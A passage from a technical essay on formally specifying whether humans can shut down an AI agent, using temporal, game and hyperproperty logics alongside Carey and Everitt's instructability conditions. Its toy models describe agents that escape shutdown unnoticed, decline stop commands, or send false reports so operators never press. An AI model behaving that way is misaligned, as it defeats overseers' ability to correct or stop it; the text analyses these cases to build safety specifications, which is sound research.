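The prefix-extension condition means that nothing an observer has seen so far rules out shutdown, whereas AG EF off means that shutdown is in fact still possible. In these models, as in any transition system without added fairness conditions, AG EF off implies the prefix-extension condition, because a path to off from the current state supplies the required continuation. The converse holds if an observer can always work out the current state from the labels, which is possible whenever there is one initial state and no state has two successors with the same label. The bypass model meets these conditions, but the hidden-bypass model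 does not, because its working state has two successors labelled "working". A system can therefore satisfy the prefix-extension condition even when nobody can stop it any more.

Lamport sets hidden variables aside, saying that a system satisfies a possibility property if and only if it does so with the variable hidden, as long as the property does not mention that variable. By his own definition, only one direction is true. A property that holds with the variable visible also holds with it hidden, but the converse can fail, so hiding a variable can make a system appear easier to stop than it is, but never harder. For example, if a variable records whether the agent has entered the bypassed state, "always possibly off" fails while that variable is visible but holds once it is hidden, because the specification then allows exactly the behaviours of the intact model.

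### Bisimulation

Having the same traces is too weak a kind of equivalence for questions about what remains possible. A stronger kind, called *bisimulation*, compares the options open at each point as well as the finished sequences. Two models are bisimilar if one can pair up their states so that the initial states form a pair and every pair meets two conditions:

- The two states carry the same label.
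- Whatever step either state can take, the other can take a step such that the two new states again form a pair.

A game can test whether the intact model and the hidden-bypass model are bisimilar. A challenger tries to expose a difference, and a defender tries to match every move. Both models start in their working states. The challenger first moves to the bypassed state in the hidden-bypass model. This step is labelled "working", so the defender matches it by staying in the working state of the intact model. The challenger then switches to the intact model and moves to stopping, a step labelled "press". The defender cannot match it because no step from the bypassed state has that label, so the two models are not bisimilar even though they have the same traces.

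The challenger must be able to switch models during the game. If the challenger had to stay in one model, the defender could choose a whole matching trace in the other. By switching after the agent has escaped, the challenger can show that the press is still available in one model but no longer in the other.

Bisimulation ignores internal differences that do not affect anyone's options. Suppose we split the intact model's working state into two states, reading and writing, both labelled "working". The agent can stay in either or switch between them, and the human can press in both. The defender can match every move, so this version is bisimilar to the original. Bisimilar models satisfy the same CTL and CTL* formulas, so AG EF off has the same truth value in both. Equal traces do not guarantee this agreement.

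### What HyperLTL and HyperCTL* can express

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced the two standard logics for comparing traces. One of them, *HyperLTL*, puts quantifiers over traces at the front of a linear formula. ∀π means "for every trace π", ∃π means "for some trace π", and off<sub>π</sub> means that π is off at the current step. Whether a HyperLTL formula holds depends only on the system's set of traces, so no HyperLTL formula can distinguish the intact model from the hidden-bypass model, which has the same traces.

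HyperLTL can express simple possibility with the formula ∃π. F off<sub>π</sub>, which means that some trace reaches off. This rules out the no-press model but not the bypass model. "Always possible" is harder to express because each prefix of a trace may need a different continuation. In the intact model, for example, the first 5 steps of the trace "working for ever" need a continuation with a press after step 5, and the first 500 steps need one with a press after step 500. A formula that begins ∀π. ∃π′ fixes one π′ for each π before it singles out any step. If it requires π′ to match "working for ever" at every step, π′ never reaches off. If it lets the match end at any time, the match can end at once, and the formula guarantees only that off is possible from the start.

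An extension called HyperQPTL solves this by also quantifying over propositions, which amounts to placing marks on time steps. With π ≡ π′ for "π and π′ carry the same labels at this step", a formula derived here for the prefix-extension condition is:

**∀π. ∀q. ∃π′. F q → ((π ≡ π′) U (q ∧ π ≡ π′ ∧ F off<sub>π′</sub>))**

For any trace and any step marked with q, some trace has the same labels up to that step and is off at that step or later.

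This does not rule out a less obvious HyperLTL formula for the condition. But a known gap in HyperLTL also involves choosing a time step. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, reports that HyperLTL cannot express *promptness*, the requirement that all traces meet a common deadline that the formula does not specify. Coenen and colleagues show that in HyperQPTL a mark q can stand for the deadline. Applied to shutdown, their formula is ∃q. ∀π. F q ∧ (¬q U off<sub>π</sub>).

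The prefix-extension condition can also be written in epistemic temporal logic, which adds an operator K for what an observer knows from the labels so far. The formula is G ¬K ¬F off, "the observer never knows that shutdown will not happen". Clarkson and colleagues state in their 2014 paper that HyperLTL can express everything in this logic, but Finkbeiner cites a later result that neither logic can express everything the other can. The difference probably comes from the definitions. The 2014 paper lets formulas use extra propositions that the system leaves unconstrained, and these can take the place of q. So whether HyperLTL can express "nothing seen so far rules out shutdown" may depend on which version one uses.

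*HyperCTL\** also allows quantifiers inside temporal operators, and a new path then starts from the current state of the path named just before it. In this logic the requirement is short:

**∀π. G ∃π′. F off<sub>π′</sub>**

At every step of every path, some path π′ from the current state leads to off. This is AG EF off in another notation, and it fails in the hidden-bypass model because π′ has to start from the bypassed state. HyperCTL* can therefore express properties that are not hyperproperties as Clarkson and Schneider defined them. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) makes this point about HyperCTL, which has the same kind of path quantifiers, and explains that new paths "branch off in the same state".

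CTL is enough to express AG EF off. HyperCTL* is useful when a requirement also compares the branches that start from one state. Coenen and colleagues give a formula for systems that can generate a secret. It holds when a run can at some point branch into two futures that look the same to an observer but differ in a secret label at the next step. If the secret label is "the agent has escaped" and is added to the bypassed state of both bypass models, the formula is true of the hidden-bypass model, where the agent can escape or carry on as before and the visible labels are "working" either way. It is false of the bypass model, where the visible label changes to "bypassed" as soon as the agent escapes. Both models fail AG EF off, and this formula identifies the one in which the overseers would not notice the escape.

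## Whose move makes the stop happen, and how likely it is

AG EF off requires a path to shutdown but does not specify who has to take it. For example, the *declining model* makes one small change to the intact model. The human can press as before, but in the stopping state the agent can either comply and go to off or decline and go back to working.

AG EF off still holds, because the human can press in the working state and the agent can comply in the stopping state. But the model also allows the agent to decline every time, however often the human presses. Those runs contain a press and never reach off, so the response pattern G(press → F off) fails. The bypass model, by contrast, satisfies the response pattern but fails AG EF off.

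The quantifier E treats everyone's choices alike, so AG EF off holds in the declining model only because the agent that the human is trying to stop could cooperate.

### Players and strategies

*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) represents who makes each choice. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, interpret its formulas over a game in which each player chooses from a set of available moves in every state, and these moves together determine the next state. A *strategy* specifies a player's move after every possible history of states. The formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off is true in a state if the human has a strategy that eventually leads to off, whatever the other players do.

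CTL's two quantifiers are the extreme cases. E corresponds to ⟨⟨human, agent⟩⟩, where all the players work together, and A corresponds to empty brackets, where the result holds whatever anyone does. AG EF off therefore means that the human and the agent can always reach off by working together. Alur and colleagues call this "collaborative possibility", and they call the version for one player against the rest "adversarial possibility". Their example is a protocol that coordinates several processors' access to shared memory. Its CTL specification required that each processor always be able to read and write eventually, but this guaranteed access only if all the others cooperated.

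For shutdown, the adversarial version is the formula for control:

**AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off**

To evaluate the formula by hand, one starts with a set containing only the off state and works backwards, repeatedly adding states from which the human can ensure that the next state is already in the set. If the human chooses the next state, at least one successor must be in the set, and if the agent chooses, every successor must be. The formula holds if the set eventually contains every reachable state.

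In the intact model, the stopping state joins the set first, because its only successor is off. The working state joins next, because the human can press. In the declining model, the stopping state cannot join, because the agent could go back to working. The working state cannot join either, because neither of its successors is in the set. The set therefore contains only off, and the formula fails.

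In both models, only one player has a choice in any given state. In such turn-based games, one player always has a winning strategy. Since the human cannot force the declining agent to shut down, the agent can ensure that it never shuts down, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G ¬off, by declining every press.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an agent of this kind. At each step the agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers ("ask"), while the human simultaneously chooses to trust it or to oversee it. The human can replace the agent's action or shut it down only when the agent asks and the human oversees, a restriction Overman and Bayati impose to isolate what makes an agent choose to defer. They prove that, under certain assumptions about both sides' incentives, a move towards autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned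 to ask near the lava and the human learned to oversee there. An agent that always plays never shuts down, so the human still has no control in the ATL sense, and safety depends on the incentives.

A railway example in Alur and colleagues reverses this arrangement. A train may enter a crossing only after a controller grants its request, so the controller can always keep a train out by withholding the grant. Overseers have the same kind of control over any action that an agent cannot take without their approval.

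An engineer who thinks no real agent would decline every press can express this in ATL as a fairness assumption. Under strong fairness, an agent that infinitely often has the option to comply must eventually take it, so the human can force shutdown by pressing again each time the agent returns to work. Weak fairness does not help, because it applies only to an option that stays available without interruption, and the option to comply disappears whenever the agent goes back to working. Alur and colleagues find the same difference for a train that keeps requesting entry from a controller who keeps refusing. However, assuming strong fairness here means assuming that the agent will eventually obey, which is much of what the engineer set out to establish.

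### Press and bypass in the same step

In the working state of the bypass model, the human can press or wait, and the agent can work or escape. The model's transitions determine what happens if only the human presses or only the agent escapes, but not what happens if both happen in the same step.

If the press takes precedence over the escape, the system moves to the stopping state. The human can therefore ensure that the system reaches off by pressing at the first step, whatever the agent does, so ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off is true at the start. If the escape takes precedence, the agent can escape at the first step whatever the human does, so the formula is false at the start.

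The formula AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off fails under both rules, because the agent can reach the bypassed state while the human waits, and off is unreachable from there. Even if the press takes precedence, the human can guarantee shutdown only by pressing immediately. If they let the agent work for a while, they can no longer be sure of stopping it later. Checking ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off only in the initial state would miss this problem.

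| Model | G(press → F off) | AG EF off | ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off at the start | AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Declining | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| Bypass, press takes precedence | holds | fails | holds | fails |
| Bypass, escape takes precedence | holds | fails | fails | fails |

When players move at the same time, sometimes neither side can force the result. Alur and colleagues describe a game in which each of two players picks one of two moves, and a condition p becomes true only if the picks match. The first player cannot guarantee that p becomes true, nor can the second guarantee that it doesn't. A stop system works like this if the human can send the command over either of two channels while the agent jams one of them. Under ATL, the human lacks control here, because an agent that happened to jam the right channel every time would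 never shut down.

### Checking against every possible agent

Another way to handle the agent's choices is to keep the CTL formula and change what it means for a system to satisfy it. *Module Checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1996) compares two drinks machines, one that chooses whether to serve coffee or tea and one that lets the customer choose. Both have the same tree of possible futures, so AG EF tea holds for both under ordinary model checking, which tests a model against a formula. But the second machine will never serve tea if every customer wants coffee.

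*Module checking* tests a formula against every possible environment. It divides the states into those where the system chooses the next state and those where the environment does. An environment may remove options in its own states, as long as it leaves at least one in each, and it may remove different options at different times. The system passes only if the formula holds in every resulting tree.

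Applying this to shutdown requires choosing whether the human or the agent is the environment. If it is the human, one possible environment is a human who never presses the button. Off is then unreachable, so even the intact model fails AG EF off. This is the wrong test, because the requirement should leave people free not to press the button. If the environment is the agent, the intact model passes, because its agent has no choices to remove. The declining model fails, because one possible agent never takes the step from stopping to off.

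If the agent is treated as the environment, module checking AG EF off gives the same result as checking AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off in every turn-based model where the players can see the state. Kupferman and Vardi call a state safe if it satisfies the goal, if the system chooses there and at least one successor is safe, or if the environment chooses there and all successors are safe. The same backward computation is used to check ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off. In the journal version, *Module checking*, Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2001) conclude that existing tools need only an easy adjustment to handle "always possibly" properties, although module checking for CTL is in general much harder than ordinary model checking.

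The response pattern needs no adjustment, because an environment can only remove runs, and removing runs cannot make a trace property fail.

Testing against every conceivable agent may be too strict. In *Module Checking Revisited*, Kupferman and Vardi (1997) relax this requirement in two ways, using the example of a machine that sells ham and cheese sandwiches. First, customers cannot see whether the ham is fresh, so their choices cannot depend on it. Similarly, an agent that cannot read whether a backup switch is armed must behave the same in both cases, which leaves fewer agents to guard against. Second, the designer may know something about the customers, such as that the machine stands in a vegetarian village. For an AI agent, such an assumption needs evidence from outside the model.

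In *Robust Satisfaction* (1999), Kupferman and Vardi also consider environments with internal states and unresolved choices of their own, which describe an AI agent more closely. Some formulas that pass module checking fail against these environments. But if AG EF off passes module checking in a turn-based model where the human can see the state, it also holds against these environments, because a human strategy that works against every sequence of agent moves also works against an agent that has not yet chosen among them.

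### Operators who cannot see the state

Basic ATL assumes that every player knows the current state. Suppose an agent runs on machine A or machine B, and at each step an operator can cut the power to one of them. If the agent is on that machine, it turns off. Otherwise it chooses where to run next, and the operator can try again. AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off holds in this *two-machine model* because the operator always knows which machine the agent is on and can cut its power.

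But if the control panel shows only "working" in both cases, the operator cannot follow this strategy. *Uniform Strategies* (2012) notes that with imperfect information, not every strategy is "playable". A *uniform* strategy prescribes the same move in all situations that the player cannot tell apart. In the two-machine model, no uniform strategy works for both possible positions of the agent, because whatever sequence of cuts the operator plans, the agent might be on the other machine each time.

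It is not enough to require that a uniform strategy exist. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) distinguishes three readings of what it means to be able to do something. They come apart here if the agent is in fact on machine A:

- *Some uniform strategy works.* This is true, because "cut A first" works, even if the operator has no reason to choose it.
- *The operator knows that some strategy works* (the *de dicto* reading). This is also true, because they know that either "cut A first" or "cut B first" will do.
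- *There is a strategy that the operator knows will work* (the *de re* reading). This is false.

Only the *de re* reading describes an operator who can reliably stop the agent. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) reaches the same conclusion from a guessing game in which a player knows that a winning move exists but cannot identify it. A specification of control should therefore include what the operator can observe. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to monitor a high-risk system, which is relevant because without monitoring they may have the power to stop it but not know how.

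A designer could restore control by displaying the agent's location or by providing one switch that cuts power to both machines. The switch is more reliable because it works even if the operator doesn't know where the agent is.

Whether the operator can guarantee a stop also depends on memory. If the agent cannot change machines, an operator who remembers cutting A can try B next, and is sure to succeed by the second attempt. An operator who follows only the written rule "if the panel reads 'working', cut A" never tries B. Players who can see the state need no memory to reach a goal such as off, because they can choose each move from the current state alone. The operator must also be able to recognise success. In their version of ATL for players with incomplete information, Alur and colleagues exclude formulas that require a player to reach a goal the player cannot observe.

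### Deadlines

Control as defined so far allows any finite delay. A *bounded response* requirement sets a limit of k steps:

**G(press → F<sub>≤k</sub> off)**

Control can also have a deadline, written AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F<sub>≤k</sub> off, and the backward computation shows which deadlines are achievable. In the intact model, the first round adds the stopping state to the set of states from which the human can force shutdown, and the second adds the working state, so the human can always force shutdown within two steps. Every round until the last adds at least one state, so in a model with n states, a human who can force shutdown can do it within n − 1 steps.

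Suppose the agent in the declining model may decline only three times in total. A human can then force a shutdown by continuing to press. Each refusal takes two steps, and the final press and shutdown take two more, so the agent is off within eight steps.

Deadlines also rule out delays that fairness assumptions allow. A fair scheduler guarantees that the shutdown program runs eventually, but not by any particular step, so G(press → F off) can hold while the version with a k-step deadline fails for every k. A deadline counted in steps limits the time to shutdown only if each step has a maximum duration.

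### How likely the stop is

None of these formulas distinguishes an agent that escapes once in a million steps from one that escapes every other step. Telling them apart requires adding probabilities to the model. The figures below are calculated from assumed probabilities.

Suppose that at each step in the working state of the bypass model, the human presses with probability 0.01, the agent escapes with probability 0.001, and otherwise the work continues. Let x be the probability of ever reaching the off state from the working state. A press always leads to the off state, an escape never does, and otherwise the system remains in the working state, where the probability is still x. So x = 0.01 + 0.989x, which gives x = 0.01/0.011 = 10/11, or about 91%. This result depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so dividing both by ten would not change it.

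This number depends on how often the human presses. Someone who wants to be able to stop the agent later needs a different number, the probability that the agent is still stoppable. If nobody presses during the first 1,000 steps, that probability is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%, at the end of them.

If AG EF off holds in a model with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, the system reaches off with probability 1. From each reachable state, some path of positive probability leads to off in at most n steps, where n is the number of states. Let c be the smallest of these path probabilities. Every block of n steps then has at least probability c of reaching off, so the probability of still being on after m blocks is at most (1 − c)<sup>m</sup>, which goes to zero as m grows.

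A guarantee that the system reaches off with probability 1 still allows long delays. In the declining model, if the human presses with probability 0.01 per step and the agent complies with 1% of presses, the system eventually reaches off with probability 1, but this takes 10,100 steps on average. The human needs an average of 100 presses, and each press takes an average of 100 steps to arrive and one more to resolve.

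The result can also fail if the probabilities change over time. Suppose that in the intact model the human presses at step n with probability 1/(n+1)², that is, 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third. This might describe an overseer who gradually loses interest. Shutdown stays possible for ever, since the probability of a press never reaches zero. But the probability that nobody has pressed after N steps is

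(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) ⋯ (1 − 1/(N+1)²) = (N+2)/(2(N+1)),

which approaches 1/2. With probability 1/2, the agent therefore never shuts down. If the probability of a press fell more slowly, as 1/(n+1), the corresponding product would be 1/(N+1), and shutdown would again have probability 1.

The same calculation applies to an agent that becomes less likely to comply after each command. If it complies with the nth command with probability 1/(n+1)², a human who keeps issuing commands forever still has a one-half chance of never stopping it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that agents built on language models generate their plans stochastically. This randomness doesn't guarantee that a persistent human will eventually succeed, because such an agent may read a growing record of its own past, including the commands it has ignored, and its probability of complying may change as a result.

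*Probabilistic computation tree logic*, or PCTL, expresses requirements of this kind by replacing CTL's path quantifiers with bounds on probability. P<sub>≥0.99</sub>(F<sub>≤k</sub> off) means that, from the current state, the system reaches off within k steps with probability at least 0.99. With AG as shorthand for "in every reachable state", three useful forms are:

- **AG P<sub>>0</sub>(F off)**: from every reachable state, off has some positive probability. This is equivalent to AG EF off.
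- **AG P<sub>≥0.99</sub>(F off)**: from every reachable state, the system eventually reaches off with probability at least 0.99.
- **AG(press → P<sub>≥0.99</sub>(F<sub>≤k</sub> off))**: after every press, the system is off within k steps with probability at least 0.99.

With the probabilities above, the bypass model satisfies P<sub>≥0.9</sub>(F off) at the start, where the probability of eventual shutdown is 10/11. It fails AG P<sub>≥0.9</sub>(F off), because that probability is zero once the agent has escaped. Similarly, the refusal rates that Biyani and colleagues report are averages over many situations, so even a low rate is compatible with a few situations in which the agent never complies. The third formula would rule out such situations if they are reachable.

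A strategy operator can also be combined with a probability bound, as in ⟨⟨human⟩⟩P<sub>≥0.99</sub>(F<sub>≤7</sub> off). This is useful for the operator who cannot see which of the two machines the agent is on. No fixed sequence of cuts guarantees shutdown, but the operator can toss a fair coin before each cut to choose a machine. If the agent cannot predict the tosses, each choice is right with probability 1/2, wherever the agent moves. After seven cuts, the agent is off with probability 127/128, or about 99.2%.

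## Requirements that compare runs: keeping the human's decision free

Obedience, availability, reachability and control all concern what a press can achieve. Independence concerns whether the press comes at all.

Suppose an agent runs a pumping station. At the first step a fault either occurs or does not. The agent then reports "warning" or "all clear" to an operator who cannot see the pumps. The button works in every state and the agent shuts down after every press, so obedience, availability, reachability and control all hold. But this operator presses only after a warning. If the agent never invents a fault, three runs are possible:

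| Run | Fault | Report | Press | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warning | yes | warning | yes | off |
| Misleading report | yes | all clear | no | keeps working |
| Quiet day | no | all clear | no | keeps working |

The log of the misleading run shows a fault, a report and no button press. To learn that the report made the difference, one has to compare this run with the one where an honest warning about the same fault led to a press. Building the operator's habit into the model and checking AG EF off would not distinguish a false "all clear" from a true one. The formula would fail after both, because this operator never presses the button after an "all clear".

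A HyperLTL formula can make the comparison. With ↔ for "has the same truth value as", the requirement "same fault, same decision" is:

**∀π. ∀π′. (fault<sub>π</sub> ↔ fault<sub>π′</sub>) → G(press<sub>π</sub> ↔ press<sub>π′</sub>)**

The honest warning and the misleading report together violate it, since both start with a fault but only one contains a press.

If faults can occur at any time, the formula needs a different form. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) gives a pattern in which two runs should have the same outputs as long as their inputs have been the same. Here that becomes (press<sub>π</sub> ↔ press<sub>π′</sub>) W ¬(fault<sub>π</sub> ↔ fault<sub>π′</sub>), where W is like U except that its second part does not have to happen.

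### Noninterference and k-safety

The idea comes from *noninterference*, a computer security requirement that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Clarkson and Schneider write it as a hyperproperty of deterministic systems: for every trace, the system must also have a trace with no high-clearance inputs and the same low-clearance events. In the pumping station, the agent's choice of report corresponds to the high-clearance commands, and the press corresponds to the observation they must not affect. "Same fault, same decision" is closest to a variant called observational determinism, which requires any two traces that start out the same for a low-clearance user to stay the same for that user.

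Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k-safety* if any violation can be proved from at most k finite beginnings of traces, whatever happens later and whatever other traces the system has. "Same fault, same decision" is 2-safety, because two logs that run as far as the press are enough to show that the same fault was followed by different decisions. If a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across its runs, proving a violation may take k logs, each showing one share. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of it running side by side. For the pumping station, this means running two copies and checking that they never have the same fault but different presses.

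Operators do not always react at the same speed, but the formula rejects two runs that differ only because one press came a step later. Replacing its last part with F press<sub>π</sub> ↔ F press<sub>π′</sub> allows for delay. The requirement still compares two traces at a time, so it is a 2-hyperproperty in the terminology of *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013), but it is no longer 2-safety, because a missing press might still come later. Adding a deadline for the press makes it 2-safety again.

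A limit on the mean shutdown time is a trace property if it applies within each run. If it applies to the mean over all runs, as in the earlier example of a hyperproperty, no finite set of logs can refute it, because enough quick shutdowns in other runs would bring the mean down. It is therefore not k-safety for any k. Clarkson and Schneider's formula takes the mean of a *set* of response times, so it counts a ten-second delay once however often it occurs. To express how often something happens, they include the transition probabilities in the states.

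### Consistent liars and honest warnings

"Same fault, same decision" fits the intended requirement badly, as four versions of the agent show:

| Agent | Runs it produces | Same fault, same decision |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with perfect sensors | honest warning, quiet day | holds |
| Sometimes misleading | all three | fails |
| Honest, but its sensors miss some faults | all three | fails |
| Always reports "all clear" | misleading report, quiet day | holds |

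The agent that always reports "all clear" passes because it never produces an honest warning that could expose the lie. The honest agent with imperfect sensors fails because its warnings change what the operator does. Its designer could make it pass by fixing the sensors or by removing the warnings. An honest agent also fails if it warns of a danger that the label "fault" does not cover, such as a leaked password. The press then differs between two runs with the same fault status, so the formula forbids the warning.

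The formula also rules out a free operator. If the operator sometimes presses for private reasons, say to go home early, there are two runs with the same fault status and different decisions. If we add a "fault" label that is always false to the intact model, the model violates the formula for this reason.

The formula also doesn't capture intent, although Thornley's condition is about what the agent *tries* to do. The agent that sometimes misleads and the honest agent with poor sensors have the same traces, so no hyperproperty over these labels can distinguish them. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, looks for evidence of intentional behaviour by comparing what a system did with counterfactual traces generated from a model. In a traffic example, an expert might ask what would have happened if the car had driven slower. Coming up with such questions puts a heavy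 burden on the expert, so the thesis also proposes two ways to generate the counterfactuals automatically.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to forbid lying itself rather than its effect. If "detected" labels the states in which the agent has noticed a fault, honesty can be written as the trace property G(detected → F warning). This rejects the consistent liar and accepts the honest agent with poor sensors. But someone has to determine what the agent has noticed, which may require access to its internal workings. The rule also covers only the facts it lists, and an agent can persuade an operator not to press using only true statements.

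Another repair is to compare each run with an honest one. If "honest" labels the states in which the agent has not misreported what it knows, the requirement might read:

**∀π. ∃π′. (fault<sub>π</sub> ↔ fault<sub>π′</sub>) ∧ G honest<sub>π′</sub> ∧ G(press<sub>π</sub> ↔ press<sub>π′</sub>)**

For every run there must be an honest run with the same fault status and the same decision. The consistent liar now fails, since it has no honest run with a fault, while falsehoods that make no difference to the press are allowed. Because of the ∃, however, no finite number of logs can prove a violation, since the matching run might be one that nobody has seen yet. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) makes the same point about generalized noninterference, a version of noninterference for nondeterministic systems, which requires that for any two traces there be a third with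 the public behaviour of one and the secret inputs of the other. The repaired formula is also easy to satisfy by accident. If operators occasionally ignore an honest warning, there is an honest run with a fault and no press, and it counts as the match for every run in which the system lies about a fault and there is no press.

Stating the requirement in terms of probabilities removes this excuse. It can require that, given a fault, a press be at least as likely under the agent's actual reports as under honest ones. If operators press after 95% of honest warnings but only 2% of false "all clear" reports, an agent that sends false "all clear" reports fails, even though every combination of report and press sometimes occurs. Requiring equality would also forbid the agent from provoking presses, a ban that Thorstad drops. Either version needs figures for how operators respond, from a model or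 experiments. Logs can then show only that a violation is more or less likely to have occurred.

A designer could instead forbid all influence except through an approved channel, such as a standard fault report. Security researchers call such an exception *declassification*. The agent could lie through the approved channel, so the rule must also prevent it from choosing what the channel conveys. *Robust declassification* is a rule of this kind for secrets. It lets a system release some secrets but forbids an attacker from influencing which ones. According to *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017), characterising this property properly requires comparing four traces instead of two. Wiring a sensor directly to the operator's panel gives much the same protection with less logic.

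### Same runs, different causes

Some facts about influence do not appear in any set of traces. For example, two pumping stations may have agents that have always been honest, so each station produces only the honest-warning and quiet-day runs. The operator at the first station decides based on the agent's report, while the operator at the second ignores the report and reads a gauge on the pump. The stations have the same traces with the same frequencies, but a false "all clear" would prevent a press only at the first. No trace property or hyperproperty can distinguish them, even with probabilities added.

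A causal model can distinguish the two stations because it specifies which variables each variable depends on. It therefore predicts what would happen if someone set one variable from outside and left the other dependencies alone. Setting the report to "all clear" in this way is written do(report = all clear). This intervention prevents the press in the first station and has no effect in the second.

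One can put this information into a set of traces by adding runs in which someone forces a false report and labeling them as interventions. Hyperproperties can then compare these runs with the others. But one can know what happens in the added runs only by already knowing how the operator decides or by holding a drill.

### Carey and Everitt's three conditions

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define safe shutdown using causal models. In their model, the agent makes a decision, the human requests shutdown (H = 0) or does not, the agent makes a second decision, and the system shuts down (S = 0) or carries on. Shutdown includes any subagents. The final variable, U, is the value of the outcome to the human, with 0 as neutral. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer the conversation so that the user does not want to leave, or open a new window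 when the user asks to stop.

An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. U<sub>S=0</sub> is the value the outcome would have had if someone had forced a shutdown.

| Condition | Definition | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | P(S = 0 \| do(H = 0)) = 1: the system shuts down whenever anyone makes the request, even where the human would not have made it | trace property, but of the model with forced requests |
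| Vigilance | with probability 1, the human requests shutdown if, given what they can see, E[U] < E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] | hyperproperty with probabilities, over actual runs and runs with forced shutdowns |
| Caution | E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0: shutting down does no harm on average | hyperproperty, an average over runs with forced shutdowns |

A weaker form of obedience requires only that the system shut down whenever the human actually requests it. The response pattern G(press → F off) expresses this as an ordinary trace property. An agent that disconnects the button after every "all clear" meets the weaker form, because this operator never presses the button then, but it fails the full condition.

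Vigilance requires the human to request shutdown whenever a request is needed. This can't be checked from a single run, because whether a request was needed depends on the average value of all the runs that look the same to the human, and on how those runs would have gone after a shutdown. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do great damage, and a vigilant human would then have no reason to request it.

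Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable agent is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. In situations where stopping is better than continuing, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the result equals that of a shutdown. In every other situation the human may face, the expected result is at least as good as a shutdown by definition. The agent therefore does at least as well overall as a shutdown would, and caution guarantees that a shutdown is worth at least 0.

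The pumping station shows how much deception this allows. Suppose a fault occurs in 10% of runs, and continuing is worth 1 without a fault and −20 with one, while shutting down is worth 0. If the agent always reports "all clear", the report carries no information, and the expected value of continuing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. A vigilant operator would press the button every time. This operator never presses it, so the vigilance condition correctly fails. But if continuing with a fault is worth −5, the expected value of continuing is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Leaving the button alone is then vigilant, and the lying agent meets all three conditions. The agent is also beneficial, although an honest one would achieve an expected value of 0.9.

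Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use deception, or withhold information, to avoid shutdown. The example shows that this claim is too strong, because vigilance measures the operator's decision against what the operator can see, which the agent controls. The conditions do rule out deception that makes the agent worse than a shutdown on average. Carey and Everitt accept a similar limit for other kinds of manipulation. Their example is an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power.

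Carey and Everitt define the conditions by behaviour instead of intention, partly because behaviour is easier to test. Instructability depends on both the agent and the particular human, so an agent that passes with an attentive operator may fail with a tired one. The main practical difficulty is that vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true values. As they point out, designers who could write U down would have much less need for instructions, because the agent could maximise U directly.

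Carey and Everitt contrast instructability with *shutdown alignment*, where the agent shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Every instructable agent is shutdown-aligned, but the converse is false. One version of the chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user says, yet it shuts down at the right times because it has worked out what the user really wants. They prove a partial converse. If a cautious, aligned agent does not always shut down, can reliably bring about shutdown, and is sufficiently uncertain about what the human wants, then it must ensure vigilance and obey the requests it actually receives.

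### If the human had wanted something else

*Non-obstruction*, which Carey and Everitt credit to Alexander Turner, is a test of control in which we imagine that the human had different values and acted on them, while the agent's policy stayed the same. For each imagined change, the policy must do at least as well as shutting down, judged by the new values. The manipulative chatbot fails this test because, if the user cared only about being obeyed, its expected value to the user would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

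Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if a human who asked for shutdown when needed would still do so after it. One direction of the proof repeats the argument for benefit. For the other, if the agent would ignore a request in some very unlikely situation, there is a possible human who makes the request in that situation and loses so much when it is ignored that the agent does worse than a shutdown. This is why the conditions require probability 1. The theorem does not require caution, so a non-obstructive agent may still make itself indispensable.

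Because the theorem is restricted to changes that preserve vigilance, it leaves out some clear cases of obstruction. Suppose a fault at the pumping station counts as a loss of 5 and the agent always reports "all clear". If the operator comes to care more about flooding, so that a fault counts as a loss of 20, the expected value falls from 0.4 to −1.1. The operator, still reassured by the reports, does not press. The agent obstructs this operator, but the theorem does not cover the case because the operator is no longer vigilant.

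Non-obstruction compares several systems, one for each version of the human, and each system has its own set of traces. Clarkson and Schneider observe that one can turn a condition on several systems into a hyperproperty of a single combined system. A specifier could build this combined system by running the agent alongside every version of the human, but would have to decide in advance which changes of mind to include.

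### Utility indifference

Another approach removes the agent's reason to influence the decision. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposes making it indifferent to whether the detonation happens.

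Soares and colleagues formalise this by adding a correction to the shutdown reward U<sub>S</sub>. After a press the agent receives U<sub>S</sub> + f(a), where a is its first action, U<sub>N</sub> is the task score and

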